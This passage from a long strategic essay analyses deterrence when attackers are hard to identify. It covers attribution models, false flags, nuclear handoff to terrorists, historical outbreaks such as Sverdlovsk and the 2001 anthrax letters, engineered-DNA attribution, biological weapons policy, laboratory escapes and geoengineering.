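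Other improvements can backfire. In one of the paper's examples, Iran has two possible attackers, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and requires 75 percent certainty before retaliating. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks. All the Israeli attacks it detects look Israeli. Half of the Saudi attacks it detects also look Israeli, and the other half look unmistakably Saudi. Iran is confident enough to retaliate after either signal. Israel takes 80 percent of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes 50 percent.

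Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi no longer proves Saudi guilt, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so Iran becomes less sure who is behind those and stops retaliating after them as well. Both countries end up attacking at every opportunity.

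Better evidence about who attacked can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the United States is willing to retaliate when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, although the warning may be false. It then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but can find it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When American officials don't find the code, they have more reason to suspect a false alarm and are less willing to retaliate. In the paper's numerical example, North Korea's chance of attacking rises from one in four to one in three.

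Similarly, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's arsenal always strengthens deterrence in the model, but adding a milder one may weaken it, because a defender unsure who attacked will be tempted to use it instead of a harsher one. Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out some objections to harsh weapons, such as the danger of normalizing nuclear first use.

### False flags

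An attacker can also mount a false-flag attack, in which it plants evidence that points to someone else. American authorities concluded that Russian military intelligence disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea and used North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame. North Korea was a convenient choice because it already had a reputation for cyberattacks.

In a version of the model where one attacker can imitate the others, it prefers to imitate communities that are aggressive or easy to imitate, and those whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. An attacker who can reproduce a community's distinctive style is less likely to be suspected, because a signal that points to such a community is more convincing.

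The possibility of imitation also protects guilty communities, because a community that others often imitate can plausibly deny its own attacks. In 2009 researchers uncovered GhostNet, a spying operation against government and commercial networks around the world that seemed to originate in China. They could not rule out that another state had operated from China to mislead investigators. The US government appears to have been very reluctant to retaliate.

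### Committing to a rule in advance

A defender may do better if it can commit to a retaliation policy before an attack, for instance by announcing a doctrine and penalizing commanders who break it. Without such a commitment, a defender that has been attacked weighs the benefit of retaliating against the risk of hitting an innocent party. It gives no weight to deterring the attack, which has already happened. A defender that commits in advance can take deterrence into account, and all attackers then attack less often.

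That does not mean promising to retaliate more after every warning. Another example in the paper has one attacker and two signals, one clear and one ambiguous. Without commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either signal, and the attacker takes every opportunity to attack. With commitment, the defender retaliates 75 percent of the time after the clear signal and never after the ambiguous one, and the attacker strikes only when its gain is high. Retaliating after the ambiguous signal does not deter attacks, because that signal is equally likely whether or not anyone has attacked.

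Baliga and colleagues object to a proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack from their territory. An attack's apparent location is weak evidence, and a larger share of warnings will be false when deterrence works well, as with nuclear alarms. They recommend directing the toughest threats at the attackers who respond to them most, who may not be the most aggressive.

This advice is harder to follow when attackers can choose how much evidence to leave. A community that promises to retaliate only when the evidence is clear gives its enemies a reason to work harder at hiding their role. The model also assumes that the defender survives and wants to punish an attacker it has identified, so it does not address whether the threat to retaliate is credible.

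It also separates attackers from defenders, whereas an armed community could be both. If B attacks A, and A wrongly blames C and retaliates, C may strike back at A. Poor attribution could also limit the war, because, as Baliga and colleagues point out, the exchange may stop if C cannot tell who hit it.

### Waltz on anonymous attack

Waltz considered the fear that a radical state might explode a nuclear weapon anonymously, for example in an Israeli city to block a peace settlement. He replied that the attacker "could not be sure of remaining unidentified", and asked who would run the risk even if the chance of retaliation seemed low. This is his usual argument that a very large C makes up for a small q.

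But a victim with several suspects may never retaliate. If it requires 75 percent certainty and the evidence never reaches that level, even a strongly suspected attacker will escape punishment, however large C is. The victim could lower its standard of proof after losing a city, but it would then be more likely to destroy an innocent community.

Waltz thought that this danger would also make states careful. He argued that a nuclear-armed Libya would have to watch even its rhetoric, because the victim of someone else's anonymous attack might claim that Libya was responsible and use the opportunity to silence it. This gives a suspect state a strong reason to appear harmless, but less reason to refrain from attacking. If Libya would suffer retaliation with probability 0.5 if it attacked and 0.3 if it did not, because others would blame it anyway, holding back would lower its risk by only 0.2.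 When a victim blames the states it already suspects, the real attacker also has much less reason to fear retaliation.

### The record of terrorist attacks

*Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013) examines whether a state could give a bomb to terrorists and escape blame. Giving terrorists a bomb makes sense only for a leader who fears retaliation but expects to stay anonymous, since a leader without that fear could attack directly. Nobody has data on anonymous nuclear attacks, so the paper looks at conventional terrorism.

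Lieber and Press used the Global Terrorism Database, which records attacks and, where possible, who carried them out. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), the share of attacks whose perpetrators were identified rose from 40 percent for attacks that killed at most four people to 73 percent for those that killed more than 100. In *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), a summary of their article, Lieber and Press report that investigators identified the perpetrators of 36 of the 37 attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.

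"Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists" argues that once the terrorists were known, it would be easy to identify the state behind them. A government would trust a nuclear attack only to a group it had worked with for years. Few states sponsor terrorists, most groups have only one or two sponsors, and among the sponsors only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Pakistan would be very unlikely to risk its survival by giving a weapon to Hezbollah, which Iran supports.

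Much of the public debate concerns nuclear forensics, which tries to match the material in a bomb to the reactor or enrichment plant that produced it. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a policy brief by Lieber and Press, attributes past successes in identifying attackers to ordinary methods such as phone intercepts, informants and tips from allies. Press pointed out that the United States had firmly identified al-Qaeda as responsible for the 11 September 2001 attacks well before the group claimed credit.

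A reader of the summary suggested that a sponsor might blame an attack on a rogue part of its own security forces. Press replied by imagining an Iranian adviser who proposes destroying two Israeli cities and then telling the world that a disloyal commander had stolen the bombs. He predicted that the adviser would be hanged, because no sensible leader would risk the country on an enemy's mercy.

This evidence supports Waltz fairly well on the risk that a state would deliberately give terrorists a nuclear weapon to attack the United States. Thirty-seven attacks are a small sample, but even the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the attribution rate is about 86 percent, far higher than needed to deter a state that would face punishment on a nuclear scale. The argument doesn't cover theft, where there is no government decision to deter. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation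 considers it more likely that terrorists would steal enriched uranium and build a crude bomb. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, similarly objects that the material might come from an individual like A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad.

The result is harder to apply to a world of armed communities. The 97 percent rate reflects the efforts of the United States and its allies, which have the world's largest intelligence services. Worldwide, more than a quarter of the attacks that killed over 100 people remained unattributed, and a community of fifty thousand people would have far fewer spies and allies than most states. The sponsor is easy to find because there are few suspects, an advantage that would disappear if 200 communities held the same capability. A community that feared retaliation would also stay silent, whereas some terrorists want credit for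 their attacks.

### Sverdlovsk, the anthrax letters and COVID-19

Investigators of suspicious outbreaks have been much slower. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies suspected that people had inhaled spores from a military laboratory in the city, which would mean the Soviet Union was violating the treaty against biological weapons. The agencies were right but could not prove it while the Soviet government controlled the evidence. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

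The case progressed only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had run the Sverdlovsk region for the Communist Party at the time of the outbreak, acknowledged that the military was responsible. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson led investigations in the city in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the laboratory. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. These findings established the source 15 years after the deaths, when the government responsible no longer existed.

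Much later, in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) reconstructed the bacterium's genome from the preserved tissue of two victims. They found no sign of genetic engineering or of selection for drug resistance, and the strain resembled wild ones from Russia. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, it took 37 years to disprove the suspicion that Soviet scientists had made the strain deadlier. The map of the victims and the direction of the wind showed that the spores came from a weapons plant, which the genome could not have shown because the plant was producing an apparently natural strain.

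In 2001, when American investigators were on high alert, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The letters praised Allah and wished death to America and Israel, and some commentators suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. The FBI investigated an American scientist, Steven Hatfill, for years before the government cleared him and paid him a settlement worth millions of dollars. FBI scientists used rare mutations in the spores to trace them to a flask at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Prosecutors were preparing to charge Bruce Ivins, the researcher in charge of the flask, when he died in July 2008.

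The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, more than eight years after the attack, and concluded that Ivins had acted alone. No court tested that conclusion. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the Justice Department was right, the letters were a false-flag attack by an insider, and a government that had retaliated because of their wording would have struck a country that was not involved.

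The origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. The first known cases appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. In 2021 a joint team from the World Health Organization (WHO) and China called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely, but the WHO's head said the question was still open. American intelligence agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, but disagreed about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. In January 2025 the CIA came to favour a laboratory origin, with low confidence. That June, an expert group advising the WHO thought the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but could not rule out a laboratory origin because China had not supplied the data the group requested.

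Sverdlovsk was an accident, the letters probably came from one man, and COVID-19 may have had a natural origin, so these cases don't show three failures to identify a hostile state. But a victim would have to rule out accidents, lone attackers and natural outbreaks before retaliating. The evidence is often in territory that the chief suspect controls, as it was in Sverdlovsk and Wuhan, and even an innocent government may hide it out of embarrassment. A threat that takes eight or fifteen years to carry out is unlikely to frighten a ruler who expects to be gone by then, and punishment may be pointless once a pandemic has begun.

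### Tracing engineered DNA

Scientists hope to use an engineered pathogen's genes to identify its makers. Genetic engineers can achieve the same result in many ways, and their training, habits and materials affect which they choose. These choices form a signature that scientists can train a computer to recognize. Investigators would first have to detect that someone had engineered the organism, then attribute it to a designer.

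Detection of genetic engineering is still unreliable. *What are our genetic engineering detection capabilities?* describes FELIX, a US intelligence research programme that tested several systems on deliberately difficult samples, including an influenza virus with a single small deletion. The best system, from Ginkgo Bioworks, was 70 percent accurate. If a detector were right 70 percent of the time for both engineered and natural organisms, and one outbreak in 100 involved an engineered organism, only about 2 percent of the outbreaks it flagged as engineered would actually involve one.

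Attribution has improved faster, at least in tests. Most of these tests use plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA that laboratories often engineer and share through public collections. A system from 2018 identified the right laboratory less than half the time. *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (2020) reported 70 percent accuracy across more than 1,300 laboratories. It also calibrated the predictions, so that those given a probability of 60 percent should be right about 60 percent of the time. Investigators need calibrated probabilities to combine a prediction with other evidence using Bayes' rule.

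*Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) found that the top teams in this public competition beat earlier models by ten percentage points, both at naming the right laboratory and at including it among their ten best guesses. The winning models were also much better at confidently excluding laboratories, which could protect an innocent suspect. *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) reports that the best system named the right laboratory 81.9 percent of the time.

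*Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids* (Camargo, Soares and Marques, 2021) describes a method that includes the right laboratory among its top ten predictions 90 percent of the time, or 76 percent of the time when using only a tenth of the DNA sequences. A list of ten laboratories would help investigators decide where to look, but it falls far short of justifying retaliation.

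All these figures probably overstate what the methods could do after an attack. Public collections hold few engineered pathogens, and a system trained on plasmids will work less well on viruses. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recommends starting with viral vectors, disabled viruses that carry genes into cells. Addgene, the main public collection, has just over 1,000 of them, and a good system might need 10 to 100 times as many. Samples from a real outbreak may also be damaged or incomplete.

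The tests also cover only laboratories that have contributed sequences. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from public collections, and a secret weapons laboratory would not contribute at all. If one of these missing laboratories designed the pathogen, a system that must choose from a list would name an innocent laboratory. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, naming an innocent party is worse than naming nobody, so a useful system would have to be able to return "unknown" as a result.

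Investigators could partly solve this problem by identifying a region instead of a laboratory, since a secret laboratory may share methods with registered ones nearby. Researchers at MIT identified the country of origin of engineered plasmids with more than 75 percent accuracy across 33 countries. This would probably work less well for communities that people join and leave freely. Biologists keep their old habits when they move, so their methods might point to the place where they trained.

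Some methods leave no signature. Engineers can join pieces of DNA without visible seams, or breed a virus through many generations of animals or cells until it has the traits they want, without editing its genes directly. They can also copy another laboratory's style, and the laboratories with the most recognizable styles would be the most convincing to frame. Attribution systems can also make mistakes, for example by treating a common contaminant as one laboratory's signature. PlasmidHawk, a system from Rice University, shows which DNA fragments support its prediction, so experts can check for such errors. Such checks matter because a government would need to persuade its allies, and perhaps the accused, before it acted.

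By the end of 2025 these methods could produce leads but could not identify an attacker on their own. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists expects that reliable attribution will also require intelligence and evidence from the pattern of the outbreak. It recommends collecting engineered sequences from high-security laboratories. Governments would have to guard this collection closely because it could help someone build a weapon. A community that had armed itself to keep outsiders away from its laboratories would have to share the sequences engineered there so that others could believe its denials.

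## Pathogens and other weapons that spread by themselves

In June 1952 a retired French physician, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, used the myxoma virus to kill the rabbits on his walled estate near Dreux. The virus escaped, and by the end of 1954 it had killed about 90 percent of the wild rabbits in France and reached Britain. Armand-Delille's role was well known. A court fined him 5,000 francs, and the head of the French forestry service later gave him a gold medal.

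Identifying the attacker is therefore only part of the problem. A conventional warhead does most of its damage where it lands, but a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attack. It reaches communities that had no part in the conflict, which gives more of them a reason to punish the attacker. It may also infect the attacker's own people. The first symptoms may appear days after the attack, and doctors may need weeks to see a pattern. By then a threat can no longer end the harm, because the attacker can't stop the disease from spreading. India and Pakistan stopped shooting after four days in May 2025, but a ceasefire would not have stopped an epidemic. A victim who retaliated with the same disease would mostly be adding to an outbreak that was already spreading toward the attacker.

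How far the harm from a biological attack spreads depends largely on whether the disease passes between people. Anthrax almost never does, so an attack would harm almost only those exposed to the spores. It could still kill a great many people and leave spores in the soil for decades. Gruinard Island in Scotland, where British scientists tested anthrax bombs during the Second World War, stayed closed until 1990. Smallpox and plague can pass between people, so the death toll depends less on the size of the attack than on how soon people stop the transmission.

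### When the disease comes back

The deterrence condition needs another term for contagious weapons. Let h be the chance that the disease returns to the attacker's community, and L the loss it would cause there. A leader who weighs both dangers will hold back when

**B < h × L + q × r × C**

The new term applies even if nobody traces the attack or retaliates for it. In the earlier example of a hard-to-trace attack, the gain was 10 and the expected punishment only 5, so the attack was worthwhile. Suppose the weapon is instead a contagious disease with an even chance of spreading back to the attacker and causing a loss of 1,000. The expected loss rises from 5 to 505, which gives the attacker a reason to hold back that strategists call self-deterrence.

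The historical evidence is mixed on whether fear of infecting their own side deters states from using pathogens. Japan's biological attacks in China in 1941 and 1942 reportedly made thousands of its own soldiers ill, so the danger is real, but it didn't stop the Japanese army from attacking. The Soviet Union turned smallpox and plague into weapons but never used them in war, though fear of American nuclear weapons explains that at least as well as fear of infection does.

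An attacker might try to remove the danger by vaccinating its own people. If losses fell in proportion to the number protected, the vaccine in the example would have to protect 99 percent of them for the attack to break even. L would then be 10, and the expected loss would be 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10. But losses from a contagious disease fall faster than that. If each case would infect five others in a population without immunity, the outbreak dies out once more than four-fifths of people are immune, because each case then infects fewer than one other person.

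Reaching such a level is hard even for a rich state. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz 2004) recounts that in December 2002 the United States, expecting a war with Iraq, set out to vaccinate nearly a million soldiers, health officials and medical workers against smallpox. The armed forces vaccinated more than 500,000 people, but by late 2003 the civilian campaign had reached fewer than 40,000 of the 440,000 it aimed for. The smallpox vaccine already existed, and Koblentz estimated that developing a new vaccine would cost $300 million to $400 million and take eight to ten years.

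A community that suddenly vaccinates everyone against a rare disease also warns its rivals, who can do the same. The pathogen may change as it spreads, so the vaccine may not work against the strain that returns. And a fully protected community would still lose its customers and suppliers. For a leader who considers these problems, vaccination would weaken self-deterrence without removing it. A leader who trusts the vaccine too much is more dangerous, because h and L, like the other quantities in the condition, are the attacker's own estimates. Self-deterrence also does not restrain Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, whose members may be drawn to a disease because it spares nobody.

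The same fear restrains the victim, because a community that threatened to answer an invasion with smallpox would also be threatening its neighbours, its allies and itself. An invader could reasonably doubt that the community would carry out the threat. Kahn considered an extreme version of this threat, a "doomsday machine" that would destroy all human life if an enemy attacked. He rejected it mainly because nobody could control it once something had gone wrong.

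### Could biological weapons replace nuclear ones?

Non-contagious biological weapons such as anthrax avoid most of this difficulty, and Baum (2015) proposed them as one possible substitute for nuclear deterrence. Nuclear war can also spread harm far from the fighting, because smoke from burning cities could darken the sky and ruin harvests. Baum estimated that the world could hold only about 50 nuclear weapons without risking such a nuclear winter. A smaller nuclear force backed by other weapons might still deter an attacker without endangering everyone else. Baum called the analysis tentative and said that every candidate weapon had drawbacks.

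In 2002, the political scientist Susan Martin argued that biological weapons were poorly suited to the battlefield but attractive as a strategic deterrent, meaning a threat that protects a state's most vital interests. They are easier to acquire than nuclear weapons, so even small states could use them to discourage great powers from intervening. Martin expected a "biological revolution" comparable to the change nuclear weapons had brought to relations among the major powers, but more widespread.

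Martin accepted that the effects of a biological attack are less certain than those of a nuclear one, but argued that the potential destruction makes up for this. Waltz made the same argument about a few surviving warheads. In the deterrence condition, the expected punishment has to be multiplied by s, the chance that the retaliation works as planned. If an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 10,000 from successful retaliation, and q and r are both 0.9, any s above about 0.12 percent is enough to deter the attack.

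Koblentz disagreed. He accepted that a biological attack could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon under the right conditions, but thought deterrence needs an assured ability to retaliate. Without experimenting on enormous numbers of people, nobody can measure a biological weapon's effects as well as engineers have measured those of a nuclear explosion. An aggressor can at least wait for favourable conditions, while a state that has just been attacked must retaliate when and where it can.

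Defences add to the uncertainty. Vaccines, masks, air filters and prompt treatment can reduce the harm from a pathogen, whereas nothing protects a city from a nuclear blast. The side that plans to strike first also knows when it will need these defences. *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Koblentz, 2015), a reply to Baum, applies the same objection to non-contagious agents. Defences need not all be kept ready all the time, because their availability alone may make a rival doubt that its retaliation would do enough damage.

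Because defences work best with warning, the owner of a biological weapon has a strong reason to keep it secret, and a secret weapon can't deter anyone. The superpowers could display their missiles because knowing about them didn't help the other side survive an attack. North Korea behaved aggressively in the late 1960s, reportedly because its leaders believed that their new chemical and biological weapons would prevent a strong American response. The Americans didn't know about the weapons and responded forcefully, and North Korea's leaders became more cautious. Iraq's plan to fire biological and chemical warheads if Baghdad suffered a nuclear attack couldn't deter Israel or the United States during the Gulf War, because neither knew of it until Iraqi officials revealed it in 1995, four years after the war.

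Martin's argument is stronger when the attacker is uncertain about a weapon than when the weapon is secret, because a weapon the attacker has never heard of adds nothing to the expected loss. Secrecy is also easily lost. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a leading Soviet biological weapons institute, defected in 1989, and the official in charge of Iraq's weapons programmes defected in 1995. An enemy who learned from a defector which disease to expect could prepare for it.

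A defender of Martin could reply that a state might announce that it has such weapons without naming the agent, much as Israel lets others believe it has nuclear weapons without describing them. Koblentz's own figures support this reply. The open literature listed about thirty pathogens suitable for causing mass casualties, and in 2003 licensed vaccines existed for only two of the most dangerous. Since 1975, however, a state making such an announcement would also be admitting that it had broken a treaty. Koblentz allowed that biological weapons may deter others from using biological weapons, or add a little to a state's general ability to deter.

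Koblentz thought biological weapons were more useful to aggressors, who benefit from surprise and may want to capture a city with its factories intact. He borrowed from Jervis a comparison to sword canes, which a nineteenth-century newspaper had called useless for defence and fit only for attack. If he is right, the spread of biological weapons among communities would mainly increase their ability to attack, without giving each a reliable way to deter attacks.

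### Whether states treat them as a substitute

Officials and journalists have long called chemical and biological weapons the "poor man's atomic bomb". The phrase implies that states turn to them because they can't get nuclear weapons, and that states with nuclear weapons have little use for them. Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, tested this with data on which states had sought or held each kind of weapon. States that pursued one kind tended to pursue the others too. But states that acquired nuclear weapons became less interested in pursuing the other kinds, and some gave them up.

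Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, found two faults in this work. One is that its data relied heavily on American government allegations that nobody could check. Horowitz and Narang listed eleven states that possessed biological weapons between 1945 and 2000, while Poor Toulabi counted six.

The other fault is that the method left out most nuclear states. The analysis estimated how likely a state was, in any given year, to begin pursuing a weapon it did not have. In Horowitz and Narang's own data, most nuclear states already had biological weapons when they built their first atomic bomb, so they could not begin to pursue them. The remaining nuclear states hardly ever started a programme, so the estimated effect of nuclear weapons was enormous.

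Poor Toulabi repeated the test with new data. Nuclear states were 0.84 times as likely as others to begin pursuing biological weapons in the simpler version of the test, and 1.99 times as likely in the version that accounted for wealth, alliances and other factors. Neither figure differed significantly from 1, the value that would mean no effect. With so few cases, the test can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Wealth made no substantive difference, although if biological weapons were a poor man's bomb, poorer states should be more likely to pursue them. Poor Toulabi also cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which remarked in the 1970s that it had never heard a "poor man" make the argument. The one leader who later made it publicly was Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of Iran's parliament, in 1988. Iraq had been attacking Iranians with gas, and Rafsanjani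 seems to have wanted a way to retaliate in kind.

The number of states able to make biological weapons has always far exceeded the number that did. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated that more than 100 states could develop them. This is mildly encouraging for a world of many communities, since most of those able to build such weapons might not want them. But the states that abstained did so under a strong international taboo and, from 1975, a treaty. Their restraint doesn't show how they would have behaved if others had regarded germ warfare as a legitimate way to protect their independence.

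### The American renunciation of 1969

The United States had worked on biological weapons for 25 years when President Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, and the programme had just begun to produce what its planners wanted. It was also becoming an embarrassment, after thousands of sheep died in March 1968 near an army nerve gas test site in Skull Valley, Utah, and as protesters objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Officials reviewed all American policy on chemical and biological warfare under a memorandum of 28 May 1969, which is listed in the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*.

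Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later investigated the Sverdlovsk outbreak, pressed for renunciation. Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who was now Nixon's national security adviser, listened to him. Meselson argued that the United States already had the most expensive means of mass killing and should not show poorer countries a cheap one. A United Nations study that year estimated the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre at $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with chemical weapons and $1 with biological weapons. Koblentz notes that nobody knows how the study arrived at these numbers, but only the ranking mattered to the argument.

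On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate" (quoted in *Biological warfare*, Issues in Science and Technology). In February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Over the next three years the government destroyed the stockpile but continued its research on defences.

The government mostly argued in public that the weapons were unpredictable, uncontrollable and of little military use. Koblentz thinks this later misled people into believing that no army could want them. He says officials also worried that such accessible weapons would spread, and believed that American nuclear and conventional forces could already do anything biological weapons might be needed for, including deterring a biological attack. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, recalled asking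 him whether the country should keep a few biological weapons as a deterrent. Nixon replied that if anyone used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em".

The most important voluntary surrender of a catastrophic capability therefore depended on having another one. The United States still threatened to retaliate, but with nuclear weapons instead. This case fits well with Horowitz and Narang's finding that some nuclear states give up their other weapons, even if the rest of their result does not hold up. A community without a nuclear arsenal or a nuclear-armed protector could not give up such a capability on the same terms.

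In 1975 a congressional investigation discovered that, even under this ban, the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of toxins that it should have destroyed years earlier. The agency's work with the army on biological agents had been so secret that no outsider checked what happened to the supplies. A community that sincerely gave up such weapons might likewise be wrong about what its own laboratories still held.

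### The convention and the programme that survived it

Britain proposed in 1968 to ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which many armies still considered useful. The Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty for both until March 1971, then gave way. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, but permits research, as well as work on dangerous agents for protective or peaceful purposes. It does not define those purposes or provide for inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

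Soon after Nixon's announcement, the Soviet leadership decided to greatly expand its programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to be a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme had a higher security classification than the Soviet nuclear programme. Kenneth Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons facilities in December 1991.

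Secrecy also hid the programme from the people who were supposed to control it. In May 1990, under pressure from Britain and the United States, the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, secretly ordered Biopreparat to stop developing weapons. According to Koblentz, Biopreparat's head, General Yury Kalinin, added to the decree a loophole that let the funding continue, then withheld the text from the institutes' directors. As president of Russia, Boris Yeltsin had similar trouble shutting the programme down. The US State Department still believes that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

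This history is discouraging for supporters of a global restriction, because the worst offender was one of the three governments that served as the treaty's official keepers. It doesn't help the case for deterrence much either. The Soviet Union gained no deterrent benefit from weapons whose existence it denied, and threats of retaliation could not stop a build-up that few outsiders knew about. Fear of nuclear retaliation may have kept the Soviets from using the weapons, but no one knows whether they would have used them otherwise.

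Some evidence suggests that the treaty restrained other governments. In Poor Toulabi's analysis, members of the convention were about a fifth as likely as non-members to begin pursuing biological weapons. Part of that difference must come from self-selection, since governments that don't want a weapon are the most willing to renounce it.

Inspection would have made cheating harder, but biological work is hard to inspect because the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon, and a modern programme needs no large stockpile that an inspector might find. In 2001 the United States ended talks on a system of checks, which it considered too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive for its drug companies and its own secret defensive work. Communities that value their privacy would also object to the intrusion.

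### Laboratory escapes

Deterrence is weakest against accidents, and pathogens have escaped by accident many times. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory, caught the disease and died, a year after the last natural case. In 2004 two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, a severe respiratory disease that had killed nearly 800 people worldwide the year before. Seven more people became infected, and the mother of one of the researchers died. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released the bacteria that cause brucellosis, and more than 10,000 people tested positive. The outbreak stayed local because brucellosis rarely passes between people.

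A stored virus may already have escaped and spread around the world. The H1N1 influenza strain that appeared in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, although influenza viruses normally change every year. Most experts suspect that someone had kept it in a freezer and that it got out through a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but nobody has established which.

Counts of laboratory accidents are badly incomplete. Stuart Blacksell and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Microbe* in 2024, searched journals and news reports from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 infections acquired in laboratories and 16 escapes. American laboratories that work with the most dangerous agents must report every possible exposure or release, and they file about 200 reports a year. The two figures measure different things, since most of the reported incidents harm no one, but the comparison shows how much goes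 unpublished even in a country that requires reports. Many countries don't require them, and military laboratories have even more reason to keep accidents secret, as the Soviet Union did with Sverdlovsk.

The threat of punishment can make laboratories only slightly more careful. Suppose that each year, skipping a safety check saves a laboratory 1 unit and adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape. If others would trace the escape with probability 0.2 and then punish it with probability 0.5, the laboratory's expected loss is the penalty divided by 100,000. The penalty would have to exceed 100,000 units to make the check worth doing. No laboratory has that much to lose, and neither does a small community, even if its mistake kills millions of people elsewhere.

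A leak usually infects the people nearest to it first, so laboratory staff should already have a strong reason to be careful. If the fear of infecting their own colleagues and children has not been enough, the threat of foreign retaliation some years later is unlikely to add much. The threat may even do harm, because a director who expects a leak to bring missiles down on the city will be tempted to hide it during the first days, when a warning could still contain the outbreak. Aviation regulators faced a milder form of this problem and chose leniency. In the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty, and everyone learns from the report.

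### Mirror bacteria, computer worms and the climate

Mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist, are the most alarming of the other technologies with some of these features. Many of life's molecules can take a left-handed or right-handed form, and living things use only one form of each. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such bacteria, and that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. The bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants across the world. The scientists judged that making them was at least ten years away and recommended against trying.

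Self-deterrence ought to be strongest here, because no community could vaccinate its own forests and crops against a weapon it had released, and retaliation would be pointless. The remaining danger comes from accidents and from people who want a general catastrophe. A global restriction would also require less sacrifice than usual, since nobody would be giving up a weapon they could sensibly use.

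Self-propagating malware is a much milder case, and states have released it. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, a program that spread from computer to computer and wiped their data. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and Russian companies reported infections as well. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia eight months later, then imposed sanctions and charged six officers, none of whom has stood trial. Russia lost little, even though it was identified as the attacker and the malware had spread back to its own companies. Technicians can restore a computer from a backup, so L was small, and the victims were unwilling to risk a wider conflict over damaged data.

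An attacker who used solar geoengineering would be easy to identify. The usual proposal is for aircraft to spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, which would cool the whole planet within a year or so. Communities could disagree about how much cooling they wanted. The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that, because the method is fairly cheap, whoever wants the most cooling could set the temperature for everyone. He called this actor the "free driver".

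The threat in this case would be counter-geoengineering, for instance releasing a gas that warms the planet. In a 2019 model by Daniel Heyen, Joshua Horton and Juan Moreno-Cruz, that threat does stop a free driver from getting its way. The outcome then depends on how far apart the countries' preferred temperatures are. They may agree on a shared amount of cooling, agree on a ban, or spend heavily on cooling and warming the planet at the same time. Bombing the aircraft would be worse still if the cooling had been offsetting a lot of warming, because the temperature would then rise quickly for everyone, including the attackers.

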